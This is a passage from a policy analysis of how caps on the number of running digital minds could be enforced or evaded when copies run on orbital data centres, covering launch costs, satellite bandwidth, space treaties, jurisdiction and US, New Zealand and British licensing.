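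Van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, considers launch costs modest. He accepts Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, so a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. At Turyshev's weights, launching a gigawatt would cost about $7 billion to $12 billion, still much less than the $35 billion to $60 billion that van Berkel gives for building a gigawatt data centre on the ground.

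Turyshev also treats communication as a separate limit, because satellites serving users on Earth must send and receive enough data to keep their customers. He measures it in bits exchanged with the ground per joule of computing. This limit could matter less for digital minds, since a mind that spent most of its time thinking, or talking to other minds on the same satellite, would exchange very little data with the ground for each hour of computing.

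### Why one large mind is harder than many small ones

Van Berkel's main objection to orbital data centres concerns the links between satellites. Cables in a data centre on the ground let every rack exchange data with every other very quickly. Satellites have to use lasers, and those on Starlink's current satellites carry up to 100 gigabits a second.

He compares the bisection bandwidth of 8,000 racks on the ground with that of 8,000 satellites flying in formation. Bisection bandwidth is the amount of data one half of the machines could send to the other half each second. It would be 28,800 terabytes a second for the racks, 2.25 for satellites in a flat grid, and 10 for satellites in a cube.

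This makes it very hard to train a large AI model in orbit. During training, each rack works on different text and then has to combine its results with those of all the other racks before the next step. Van Berkel estimates that the racks perform about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses from one half of the racks to the other. At 10 terabytes a second, the satellites could perform 5 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations a second, compared with 2 × 10²¹ on the ground. Most of their chips would sit idle, and he estimates that the cost would rise a hundredfold or more.

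Independent copies avoid this problem. A mind that fits on one satellite can think without sending anything to the others, so a thousand satellites can run a thousand times as many copies as one. For the same reason, van Berkel thinks running trained AI models on single satellites looks promising.

A mind too large for one satellite would have to send data between satellites constantly. Suppose an emulation needs 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so it has to be split between two satellites that each run half the brain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each fires about once a second and it takes 37 bits to identify which one fired, the satellites would have to exchange up to about 3 terabits a second. With a link of 100 gigabits a second, the emulated person would think at about a thirtieth of human speed.

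SpaceX may remove that limit for minds of this size. ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä* reports that the company plans to fly satellites in clusters of about ten, with some 10 terabits a second of capacity inside each cluster. One cluster could then run the emulation at human speed. An emulation that needed 10²² calculations a second would take 20,000 satellites, or 2,000 clusters, and depend on much longer laser links, which carry less data.

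Limits on the links between satellites therefore matter most for very detailed emulations. They would do little to stop an operator from running many smaller minds, which is the most likely way to break a cap on the number of copies.

### What it would cost to break a cap

The table below scales Forethought's totals down to one 120-kilowatt rack. The last column assumes the rack runs 500 copies, each needing 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

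| Where the rack runs | Cost over five years | Cost per copy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $4.5 million | $1,800 |
| Orbit, at $250 per kg | $5.8 million | $2,300 |
| Orbit, at $100 per kg | $4.2 million | $1,700 |
| Orbit, at $50 per kg | $3.6 million | $1,500 |

The cost per copy varies as widely as estimates of the brain's computing power. On the ground, a copy that needed 10¹³ calculations a second would cost about $18 a year, and one that needed 10¹⁸ would cost about $1.8 million. The ratio of orbital cost to ground cost is the same whatever the computing requirement.

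At today's launch price, computing in orbit is clearly more expensive than on the ground. The chips for one rack cost about $3.1 million. Launching the satellite at $1,500 per kilogram would cost another $2.6 million at SpaceX's advertised weight, or $6 million to $11 million at Turyshev's. The operator would also have to build the satellite and replace it after about five years.

Someone who wanted to exceed a cap could also do so on the ground. The simplest way is to run the copies legally in a country without a cap, which would cost about as much as running them at home. Another is to hide a rack. It would use as much electricity as about a hundred American homes, so a warehouse could hold one without attracting much attention, but the police might find and seize it.

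Orbit makes more sense for an operator who expects to get caught on the ground. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, a satellite costs about $1.3 million more over five years than a rack on the ground. If the police would otherwise be likely to seize $3.1 million of chips early on, the satellite could be cheaper even without counting fines. A customer who rented time on someone else's satellite would not have to pay for a launch in advance.

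A cap could also make evasion more profitable. Shulman and Bostrom argue that unlimited copying could push wages down to the cost of running a mind. If it did, a copy that cost $500 a year more to run in orbit would lose money. An effective cap would make digital workers scarce and keep their wages up, and anyone running extra copies in orbit would earn those wages. The better a government enforced the cap on the ground, the more an operator could afford to pay to get around it.

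## Whose law applies on board a satellite

When an operator moves extra copies into orbit, the copies leave every country's territory, but the operator almost always stays under the law of at least one country. Three treaties, opened for signature in 1967, 1972 and 1975, tie each satellite to particular states and give those states powers and duties over it. None of the treaties mentions software, so the effect of a cap in orbit would depend on how states used their existing powers.

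### What the treaties provide

The United Nations (2002) has published the treaties in one volume. The United States, Russia and China have joined the Outer Space Treaty, and the Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy institute, counts 116 parties.

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state can claim any part of outer space as its own, whether by declaring sovereignty or by using or occupying it. A satellite above Brazil is therefore outside Brazilian territory, and Brazilian law does not apply on board just because of the satellite's position.

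Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for the space activities of its companies as well as those of its own agencies. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define the appropriate state. The company's home country normally fills this role, though a country from which the company controls the satellite might also qualify.

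Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite, called the state of registry, keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and any personnel. That state's law applies on board, much as the law of the flag state applies on a ship on the high seas.

Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state can register a space object, meaning a state that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a satellite has several launching states, they must agree on which of them will register it. The state of registry reports the launch date and place, the orbit and the "general function" to the United Nations. "Data processing" would probably be an acceptable description of the function, both for a satellite that forecasts the weather and for one that runs 50,000 copies of a digital mind.

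The Liability Convention of 1972 uses the same definition of a launching state. Launching states must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if nobody was careless, but for damage to other spacecraft only if they were at fault. Damage means death, injury, harm to health or loss of property. If a satellite broke a country's cap on running digital minds, the country would have suffered none of these and could not claim compensation.

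SpaceX is an American company that launches from American soil, and the United States registers its satellites. If Congress capped the number of running copies, it could therefore apply the cap to Starmind under existing treaties.

### Claims of a legal vacuum

In the JURIST commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma calls orbital computers "Legal Ghost Ships" that no democracy can audit or subpoena. Sharma argues that a court on Earth cannot seize a server in orbit and that the launching state has no treaty obligation to enforce foreign privacy laws.

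Both arguments are sound, but they don't mean that no law applies on board. An American court cannot send a marshal to a satellite 550 kilometres up, but it can order SpaceX to hand over its records or switch off the satellite, and it can jail managers who refuse. Sharma also assigns the duty of supervision to the launching state, but Article VI assigns it to the "appropriate" state, so a company cannot escape its home country's supervision by buying a launch abroad.

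Two Portuguese lawyers, Lupi and de Sá e Frade, conclude in *In orbit* (2026) that orbital data centres are "not in a regulatory vacuum". They expect several countries to claim authority over the same constellation. Loring goes further in *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026), imagining China and Russia applying their laws to a satellite while it passes overhead. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bars claims of sovereignty over outer space, gives them little basis for that. In 1976, several equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above them, but other states did not accept the claim.

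A law can also apply in orbit without any claim to territory there. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, points out that New York's data breach law depends on where the victims live, so it would cover a breach on the Moon. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies on several independent grounds, and a legislature could use most of them for a cap on running digital minds.

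| Ground in the GDPR | Equivalent in a cap |
|---|---|
| The company has a stable presence in the EU | The cap covers every copy the company runs, wherever the computer is |
| The company offers goods or services to people in the EU | The cap covers copies whose work the company sells to residents |
| A member state's law applies under international law | The cap covers copies on satellites in the country's register |

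Giannoni-Crystal separates the power to make such rules from the power to enforce them. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, which had no presence in the EU, to suspend its service. The app disappeared from app stores, but the website stayed up. A foreign operator of digital minds with no local staff or property could ignore a cap on their number in the same way. Giannoni-Crystal expects that, for now, every orbital data centre will depend on ground stations, assets or customers in some country, which gives that country something to act against.

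### The missing duty

A satellite's state of registry may not be the state with the cap. Nothing in the treaties obliges it to enforce another state's cap, and this is the main gap in the law. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to make sure that their companies comply with the treaty, but the treaty does not limit the number of copies of a digital mind. Article IX allows a state to ask for consultations about harmful interference with its activities in space, but extra copies on somebody else's satellite would not interfere with those activities.

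A country without a cap could therefore register satellites running many digital minds without breaking any rule. Its neighbours would be in the same position as if the minds were running on its own territory.

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law in space. States that joined a treaty capping the number of running digital minds would therefore have to respect the cap in orbit too, unless they had written in an exception. Article III does not cover a cap passed by one country's parliament, because that is only national law.

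### A satellite with four countries

Suppose a satellite is launched from country A. A subsidiary in country B ordered the launch, which makes B a launching state, and B registers the satellite. The parent company, in country C, owns the satellite. The satellite runs copies of minds that engineers created in country D.

| Country | Connection | What it can do about the copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Launch site | Refuse the launch or attach conditions to it |
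| B | Register | Apply its own cap on board and punish the subsidiary |
| C | Owner | Order the parent company to obey C's cap, wherever the copies run |
| D | Origin of the minds | Punish people in D who sent the copies abroad |

If only C has a cap, the cap works as long as the parent company has something to lose in C. If only D has a cap, D can do almost nothing once the files have left, because the treaties give the minds' country of origin no authority on board. It is also unclear whether C is a launching state, because the conventions refer to a state that procures a launch but don't settle whether a company's purchase counts as its country's.

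Two countries could also make conflicting demands. C might order the company to end its extra copies while B recognised digital minds as persons and treated ending a copy as killing. The company might be able to satisfy both by pausing and storing the copies, but only if B allowed that. The treaties do not rank either country's law above the other's.

*Houston, We Have a Problem* (Persad-Ford, 2022) proposes amending Article VIII to set up a hierarchy of criminal jurisdictions in space, and a similar hierarchy could settle this dispute. But under Article XV, an amendment takes effect only once a majority of the parties, now 59 states, accept it, and it binds only the states that have accepted it.

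### Sales in orbit

A satellite can stay on the same register when its owner changes. After Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, Britain transferred several satellites to the Chinese register. Kerrest (1999) lists three of them, AsiaSat-1, Apstar-1 and Apstar-1A, though other accounts give a different list. The transfer was possible because Chinese rockets had launched the satellites, so China was already a launching state.

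In the 1990s a Swedish company bought BSB-1A, a British television satellite already in orbit. Sweden was not one of its launching states, and the satellite was still on the British register in 2012. *One of the Issues of Commercial Significance*, a note by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear whether a buyer's country has to register such a satellite, or whether liability stays with the original launching state. Dasgupta, in a thesis at McGill University, warns that a state can end up with legal jurisdiction over a satellite, and liability for it, after someone in another country has taken control.

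Selling a satellite abroad could undermine a cap on running digital minds even if the state of registry wanted to enforce it. If a company in a country with a cap sold its satellite to a buyer in a country without one, the cap would in theory still apply on board. But the buyer would hold the passwords and might have nothing in the seller's country for a court to seize.

The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008) suggest that after such a change the state of registry "could" tell the United Nations who the new operator is and whether the satellite's function has changed, but this reporting is voluntary. An operator can also avoid a sale by renting out time on the satellite, and the register does not list customers.

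### Minds that arrive by radio

A mind sent to a satellite by radio is not a launched object, so it has no entry in a register. ADA Space's upload of Qwen3 required no new registration. If a company in D sends a thousand copies of Ada to B's satellite, B's law applies to them as soon as they arrive, even if D allows only a hundred.

Article VI helps a little here because it requires continuing supervision, so a government that approves a satellite and then ignores it for ten years breaches the treaty. A government could lawfully require its operators to report every mind they upload, but it has no duty to ask about minds in particular.

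If countries recognised digital minds as persons, lawyers might also argue over whether the copies were "personnel" under Article VIII. B would have jurisdiction either way. D might still claim the copies as its nationals, as countries do with their astronauts.

### Computers built in space

An operator could launch the parts of a computer separately and assemble them in orbit. Both conventions count component parts as space objects, so each part would have a state of registry. If the parts came from different countries, those countries would have to agree on whose law governed the finished machine.

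A computer made from lunar materials is a harder case. If a factory on the Moon launched it into orbit, the state that owned the factory would arguably be a launching state, because the definition covers a launch from a state's "facility". If the computer stayed on the Moon, nobody would have launched it. Article VIII mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but only in a sentence about who owns them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 gives states jurisdiction over their equipment and installations on the Moon, but none of the five countries whose space agencies have landed spacecraft there has ratified it.

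The builder's home country would still have a duty to supervise, because Article VI covers activities whether or not they involve a launch. This reasoning fails only if no company or government is responsible for the project. If running copies built the computer for themselves, for example, it would be hard to say which country's national activity it was.

### Leaving the Outer Space Treaty

Article XVI lets a state leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving written notice. The Liability and Registration Conventions have their own withdrawal clauses, also with a year's notice, so a state could leave one treaty and remain in the others. Saudi Arabia used a similar clause to leave the Moon Agreement in January 2024.

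A country that wanted to host unlimited copies of digital minds would gain little by leaving the Outer Space Treaty, because the treaty does not restrict copies. It would no longer have a duty to supervise its companies' activities in space, but it would lose the treaty's guarantee of jurisdiction over its satellites. Most space lawyers think the ban on claiming territory would still bind it as customary law, which binds states because they consistently accept it as law. Withdrawal would become a serious problem only if states added a cap on copies to the treaty.

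### Power over nationals and companies

Many countries already prosecute their citizens for certain crimes committed abroad, such as bribing foreign officials. A country with a cap could likewise make it a crime for its citizens and companies to run extra copies anywhere, including on a foreign satellite, and could stop its banks from lending to operators who do.

A government can influence satellite operators without prosecuting them. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that during the conflict between Iran and the United States, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the American government.

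SpaceX could not easily escape such measures by leaving the United States, where it has factories, launch sites and government contracts. A small firm that owns only software and rents time on foreign satellites could set up elsewhere within weeks, and its founders could eventually change their citizenship.

### The space station as a precedent

States have already agreed on how to share jurisdiction over one large object in orbit, the International Space Station. The 1998 agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), names fifteen governments. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) describes their dilemma over whether to treat the station as a single object. They decided that each partner would register the modules it supplied.

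For patents, the partners treat anything done in a module as done in the territory of the country that registered the module. For crimes, each country may instead prosecute its own nationals, whichever module they were in. If an astronaut endangers another partner's national or damages another partner's module, the astronaut's country must discuss the case with the affected country on request. The affected country can then prosecute if the astronaut's country agrees or does not give an assurance within 90 days that it will submit the case to its own prosecutors.

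Chatzipanagiotis and Moro-Aguilar (2014) contrast this with the usual rule under Article VIII, which gives jurisdiction to the state of registry. States with caps could copy both parts of the arrangement, holding operators responsible by nationality and letting an affected state step in when the operator's own country did nothing.

The agreement also requires the consent of all the partners before a company from a non-partner country can use a module or have one transferred to it. A similar clause could keep unapproved customers off a shared data centre.

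The module rule would work less well for a mind too large to run on one satellite. If an emulation ran half on a satellite registered in one state and half on a satellite registered in another, each state would have jurisdiction over half the computation. A rule based on the operator's nationality would avoid this. The precedent also comes from a small group of governments that wanted to cooperate, and none of their astronauts had a financial reason to work in the module with the weakest laws.

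### Digital flag states

Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) proposes extending the law of the state of registry to a satellite's data. Its author, Joseph Yaffe, is the chief legal officer of Aetherflux, which would benefit from the change. He worries that banks and hospitals will avoid orbital data centres if regulators can treat data as exported whenever a satellite flies over another country.

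Yaffe proposes that, for data privacy and export control, regulators treat a satellite as the territory of the country that licensed it. Other countries' data laws would apply only at ground stations, which would work like customs gates, and flying over a country would have no legal effect on the data. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

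The territorial principle goes further than Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, which grants a state jurisdiction and control over a satellite but does not make the satellite its territory. The space station partners made a similar assumption for patents, but they did so by treaty. A rule that only American regulators adopted would not bind Europe.

The proposal would remove any doubt that an American cap covered American satellites, but a copy would no longer fall under its own country's cap as soon as it was transmitted to a foreign satellite. The country could require a permit to transmit minds from its ground stations, but an operator could send the file over the internet to a station abroad and transmit it from there.

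Loring suggests basing jurisdiction on where the operator has its legal seat and main operations. That would suit a cap on running digital minds better than basing it on where the satellite is registered, because a company can choose where to register a satellite more easily than it can move its engineers.

### Registries of convenience

Shipping companies have long registered vessels in countries with low costs and weak rules, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (von der Dunk, 2012) examines whether satellite companies could do the same as private spaceflight grows. An article in The Space Review warns that they could use foreign registers to avoid patents. An operator who wanted to avoid a cap on running digital minds would have the same incentive to register abroad.

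Registers of convenience are harder to set up in space than at sea. A country has to be a launching state before it can register a satellite, although having a local subsidiary order the launch may be enough to qualify. A launching state also takes on unlimited liability for damage, so a small country might hesitate to register thousands of satellites that could fall on people or property. It could demand insurance and high fees, but those costs depend on the satellites' weight and orbit rather than on how many minds they run.

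The company's home country still has to supervise it under Article VI. This is a strong safeguard against an American firm registering its satellites in a tax haven, but it fails if the firm and its owners move there too. The General Assembly has recommended that the state responsible for operating a satellite should also register it. If that were compulsory, a company could no longer register its satellites outside its home country. Some satellites would still be unregistered, though. UNOOSA (2023), the UN's space office, counted 15,550 registrations for almost 17,000 launches.

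### What a cap treaty would have to add

A treaty on caps would need at least the following rules to work in orbit:

- Each party enforces the cap on satellites in its register and on its own nationals and companies everywhere. The overlap matters because a satellite can change hands while its register stays the same.
- Each running copy counts towards one country's limit. Without such a rule, the copies on the satellite with four countries might count in B, C and D at once, or in none of them.
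- Operators report computing capacity, customers and uploaded minds to the state of registry. Checking those reports is a separate problem of inspection.
- A country that buys a satellite in orbit becomes a launching state, so that it can register the satellite, and no party allows a sale to a buyer whose country has not accepted the cap.
- If the responsible state does not act within a fixed time, another party may prosecute the operator, as on the space station.
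- Satellites launched before a state withdraws remain subject to the cap. The station agreement has a similar provision, under which duties concerning liability and shared data survive withdrawal.

None of this would bind a country that refused to join, but the parties could restrict its access to their markets. Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe a draft EU Space Act that would let companies supply space-based data in the EU only if it came from satellites in the EU's register. Parties to a cap treaty could likewise refuse to buy work from minds on unapproved satellites. That would be hard to enforce for services such as writing or programming, because a customer cannot tell from a finished report whether the mind that wrote it was in orbit.

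A new treaty is unlikely. In April 2026 an American delegate told the UN's legal subcommittee on space that "We do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. But the existing Registration Convention lets a satellite's launching states agree among themselves on jurisdiction and control over it, so country A could refuse to host a launch until B promised to enforce A's cap on board.

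## Launch and radio licences as the point of control

A state has the most power over a computer before launch, while it is still on the ground and officials can open or confiscate it. An American company that wants to launch a satellite like SpaceX's AI1 needs a launch licence and a radio licence, and the American government also has to file the satellite's frequencies with an international agency. Officials can object at each step, but nobody has the job of asking how many minds the computer will run.

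### The launch licence

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of its regulations, and American companies need its permission even when they launch from another country. FAA engineers mainly assess the danger to people and property along the rocket's path. The FAA also reviews what the rocket will carry, in a check called a payload review. After consulting other departments, it can refuse a payload that would endanger public safety or property, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations.

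The company has to describe the satellite's size, materials, owner, orbit, function and planned operations over its lifetime. It must also disclose any encryption of data the satellite stores or transmits. It does not have to list the software, so "computing for commercial customers" would be a truthful and probably sufficient description.

The FAA could refuse a satellite for running extra copies of a mind only if this fell under one of its grounds for refusal. A cap that Congress passed as an ordinary law would not fit any of these grounds easily. But if the United States joined a treaty with a cap, the cap would become an international obligation, and the FAA could arguably use its existing powers to refuse a payload that would break it.

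The FAA used the payload review this way in 2016, when it approved a private Moon lander, a kind of mission that no agency regulated. It did so after the company, Moon Express, volunteered extra information about its plans. The FAA said that the decision did not extend to other missions, and the lander never flew. Payload review happens only once, and the FAA has no authority over what a company uploads after the rocket has released its satellite.

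### The radio licence

The FCC can refuse to license a satellite because its radios would interfere with others, it would create too much debris, or the licence would not serve the public interest. The FCC reads the last ground narrowly, although it sounds broad enough to cover almost anything, including a cap on the number of running digital minds.

A decision in July 2026 shows how narrowly the FCC interprets its powers. Reflect Orbital, a Californian start-up, wanted to launch Eärendil-1, a test satellite with an 18-metre mirror to reflect sunlight onto the Earth at night. More than 1,800 public comments raised concerns about the effects on the night sky and the space around the Earth. The FCC still authorised the company to deploy the satellite and operate it on certain radio bands. The Space Review quotes the FCC's finding that operating the mirror was "too attenuated" from approving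 the use of spectrum and was therefore "beyond the Commission's authority". The FCC took the same narrow view of its powers when it approved Starmind four months later.

The FCC considers the public interest in a way that favours applicants. According to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*, the FCC based that approval on a policy in the Communications Act of 1934 of encouraging new technologies. The same provision puts the burden of proof on anyone who opposes a new technology, so a group that wanted the FCC to refuse a satellite running digital minds would have to make the case against it.

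The FCC is becoming less likely to refuse licences. Under new rules adopted in July 2026, known as Part 100, it will "default to yes" for applications that meet its standards, according to Mondaq's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 2)* (2026). The standard steps take about four months in total, with 30 days to check that an application is complete, 30 for public notice, objections and replies, and 60 for the FCC to identify any remaining problems. Starmind took ten months under the old rules. SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency has since removed environmental review from satellite licensing.

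### The international frequency filing

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps a register of the radio frequencies that satellites use. Only governments can submit entries, so the FCC files them for American companies. The ITU's engineers check that the frequencies and power levels follow international rules, and operators whose entries are filed early gain some protection from interference by those whose entries come later. Each entry describes the satellite's orbit, antennas and transmitters, but not its computers.

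The ITU cannot stop a launch or fine a company, so its rules have force mainly because governments write them into their own licences. HeadTopics reports that the FCC requires SpaceX to keep to the technical details in its ITU filing. The FCC's four deadlines for Starmind also follow the ITU's pattern for large constellations.

A company can also choose which government files for it. In 2021 Rwanda filed for constellations of more than 300,000 satellites, although it has no rockets. A company that wanted to run extra copies could ask a similar country to file for its frequencies, and the ITU would have no grounds to object.

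### Permits in New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand, where the American company Rocket Lab has a launch site, comes closer to regulating satellites by their purpose. Under a 2017 law, every payload launched from the country needs a permit, and the minister can refuse payloads that are against the national interest. In 2019 the government ruled out payloads that would contribute to nuclear weapons programmes, and those intended to harm other spacecraft or seriously damage the environment. It could add satellites intended to break a population cap to that list, though the minister would still depend on what applicants said about their intentions.

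Britain has the advantage of keeping control after launch. The Outer Space Act of 1986 requires British people and companies to hold a licence to operate a satellite as well as to launch one, wherever the launch takes place. The government can refuse a licence if the activity would threaten public safety, national security or Britain's international obligations. It can attach conditions that allow officials to inspect the operator's facilities and equipment, and it can change or revoke the licence later. A British regulator could therefore act if it learned that a digital mind had been sent to a satellite by radio three years after launch.

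| Approval | Main grounds for refusal | Could the regulator refuse because of the minds on board? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA payload review | Safety, national security, foreign policy, international obligations | Probably only under a treaty |
| FCC radio licence | Interference, debris, public interest | Not on the FCC's current view of its powers |
| ITU filing | Conflict with frequency rules | No |
| New Zealand payload permit | Safety, international obligations, national interest | Yes, if ministers decided it mattered |
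| British operator's licence | Safety, national security, international obligations | Probably only under a treaty, but at any time |

### The American debate on new activities

Congress has never given any agency general power over what companies do in space. The Commerce Department licenses satellites that take pictures of the Earth, and for national security reasons it can order their operators to stop photographing an area. No licence gives an agency similar control over computing in orbit.

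Politicians have argued for a decade about who should fill the gap, a job called mission authorisation. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), the Obama administration chose the Transportation Department, but Republicans in Congress preferred Commerce and nearly passed a law giving it the job in 2018. The Biden administration's 2023 proposal also failed.

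In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which told the Commerce Department to create a process for "novel" space activities without waiting for Congress, but did not define "novel". Mondaq's *The US Office Of Space Commerce Seeks Industry Feedback* describes a first meeting with companies in December, where officials discussed repairing satellites, commercial space stations and work on the Moon. Commerce released a fuller proposal in March, and Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes 'Space Commerce Certification' Process* (2026) includes orbital computing among the possible activities.

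Under the proposal, a company describes its mission to Commerce, which sends the description to the departments of War and State, the FAA, the FCC and NASA. If they all agree, Commerce issues a certificate, which can include conditions the agencies requested. The FAA could then accept the certificate in place of most of its payload review, but not the safety checks. In principle, the certificate could include a cap on the number of running digital minds, because any one of the agencies could insist on it.

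In practice the scheme is weak. The Commerce Department invited companies to join a pilot by 5 October 2026, but Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and the certificates have no direct legal effect. A company that disliked a condition could go without a certificate. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has also promised a "presumption of approval", which is hard to reconcile with a limit that some applicants would fail to meet.

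Lawyers and analysts have criticised the process for other reasons. Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) argues that Commerce calls it voluntary to avoid the public consultation that federal law requires for new regulations. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that it may add to the bureaucracy it was meant to cut. House science committee chairman Brian Babin has not decided whether Congress needs to pass a law.

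### Who can launch

Launch licences are a good place to enforce a rule because few organisations can reach orbit. By the end of 2025 nine countries had working rockets that had reached orbit: the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea. European countries share a tenth programme through the European Space Agency. Roughly two dozen companies and state agencies, about a third of them Chinese, build or operate these rockets.

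Fewer still could launch a large computer. A 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 1.7 tonnes by SpaceX's figures, and between four and seven tonnes by Turyshev's. At the higher weights, only the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and Europe have rockets that could lift one.

SpaceX launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2024, by most estimates, and in 2025 it flew about 165 Falcon 9 rockets, roughly half of the world's orbital launches. China came second. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would therefore probably cover more than 90% of the mass launched into orbit. Any fleet large enough to run far more digital minds than a national cap allows would, at least for now, have to fly on American or Chinese rockets.

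Launches may not stay this concentrated. Blue Origin and several Chinese companies are developing large reusable rockets, and the White House wants American launch sites to support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. A few launches would also be enough to break a cap. On the lowest estimate of what a mind needs, one satellite would be enough, and any of the six could launch it.

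### What a cap condition would require

A government that wanted to enforce a cap through licences would have to write the cap into them explicitly rather than rely on voluntary promises. In the Starmind case, the FCC accepted SpaceX's commitment to coordinate with the National Science Foundation instead of formally requiring coordination. The American Astronomical Society is still worried by the omission, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026).

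A cap condition could have four parts:

- The operator declares the number and type of chips, their memory and their power supply, and inspectors compare the declaration with the satellite before launch.
- The chips run only programs that carry digital signatures from both the operator and the regulator. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
- The operator reports every mind it uploads, how many copies it runs, at what speed and for which customers.
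- The regulator can lower the limit or revoke the licence, and the operator must first show that it can shut the satellite down.

The declaration would be the easiest part to check, because the hardware is still on the ground. Converting it into a number of copies is harder. If the regulator in the country that allows 10,000 copies assumes that a mind needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, each AI1-type satellite could run 500 copies, and 20 satellites would use up the whole cap even if they were all used for weather forecasting. If the regulator counts only the minds that operators declare, an operator who declares none uses up none of the cap. A compromise would be to count every satellite at its full capacity unless its owner accepts the signature lock.

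The lock might work better in orbit than on the ground, where an owner can replace the chips. Replacing a satellite's chips would require sending another spacecraft. But the regulator would have to approve every customer's program, including those that had nothing to do with minds, and would learn many trade secrets. The lock would also have to limit how many copies of each program could run at once, because otherwise an operator could run 500 copies of one approved mind.

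Reporting would need few new procedures. According to GeekRadar, SpaceX must already tell the FCC twice a year how many satellites are in orbit and how many have re-entered the atmosphere. The agency could ask about running copies on the same form. The Communications Act lets the FCC revoke a licence if the holder breaks its conditions, and change one if that serves the public interest. But revoking a licence would make it illegal to send the satellite radio commands, including the command to shut down, so the operator would have to send that command before the revocation took effect.

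A government could also approve satellites in phases. The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) urged the FCC to do this for Starmind, with strict reporting and clear benchmarks that SpaceX would have to meet before expanding. The foundation was concerned about collisions and debris, but the same approach would let a regulator compare reports on running copies with other evidence before allowing more satellites. Phased approval would conflict with Starmind's present licence, which SpaceX could lose for launching too few satellites. Congress or the FCC would have to relax the launch deadlines before a cap could slow the fleet's growth.

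### Ways around the condition

Software is the obvious weakness of licensing, because a company can upload the minds after launch. Without the signature lock, the regulator would rely on the company's reports for the rest of the satellite's life.

The company may also be honest when it applies and change its mind later. A satellite that analyses crop photographs uses the same chips as one that runs minds, and its owner could switch to running minds if that paid better. A licence could require approval for any change of use, just as cities require planning permission before a shop becomes a nightclub. But neighbours notice a nightclub, whereas an operator who rents out computing time might not know that a customer had started running minds, especially if the customer encrypted the work.

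A country that can launch may also refuse to join the cap. American export rules give the United States some influence, since they have long kept satellites with American components off Chinese rockets, but they do not stop China from launching its own satellites with its own chips. Limits on satellite images are a possible precedent. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. Foreign pictures improved, and in 2020 the Commerce Department relaxed the limit from a resolution of two metres to 40 centimetres. American operators would probably demand similar relief from a cap if Chinese satellites were running as many copies as their owners liked.

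The launch company may own the computers, as SpaceX will with Starmind. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that the company plans to launch the first of them on Starship in the third quarter of 2027. A separate launch company has some reason to question a suspicious customer, since a bad payload could endanger its own licence. SpaceX would have no outside customer to question, though the government would have only one company to supervise. The government also relies on SpaceX to launch its astronauts and many of its military satellites, so grounding the company's rockets over a breach of the cap would hurt both sides.

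Governments often exempt themselves from their own rules. The FAA does not review payloads that the US government owns or operates, and federal agencies get their radio frequencies from an office other than the FCC. Limits on commercial images do not apply to spy satellites. A cap that worked only through commercial licences would leave the armed forces free to run as many digital minds as they wanted, and other governments would have little reason to keep to a limit that the largest operators ignored. A treaty could include government satellites, but military secrecy would make governments' reports on them hard to trust.

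### Ground stations and laser links

Control over radio gives a government some power over satellites after launch. The FCC also decides whether foreign satellites can use ground stations in the United States or serve American customers (Randolph, 2026, *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers*). It could require operators to respect a cap on digital minds as a condition of access. Under the new rules, the FCC still reviews each application for market access individually, so it would find it easier to question a foreign operator about the digital minds it runs than an American one with a standard application.

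Ground stations matter most to satellites that depend on radio. A satellite at 550 kilometres circles the Earth about every 95 minutes and stays in view of any one station for about ten minutes. An operator who wants regular contact needs stations in several places, often in several countries, and each government can refuse to allow one. Sending a 16-gigabyte model, about the size of the one on China's Three-Body satellites, would take 21 minutes at 100 megabits a second, which means at least three passes over the same station.

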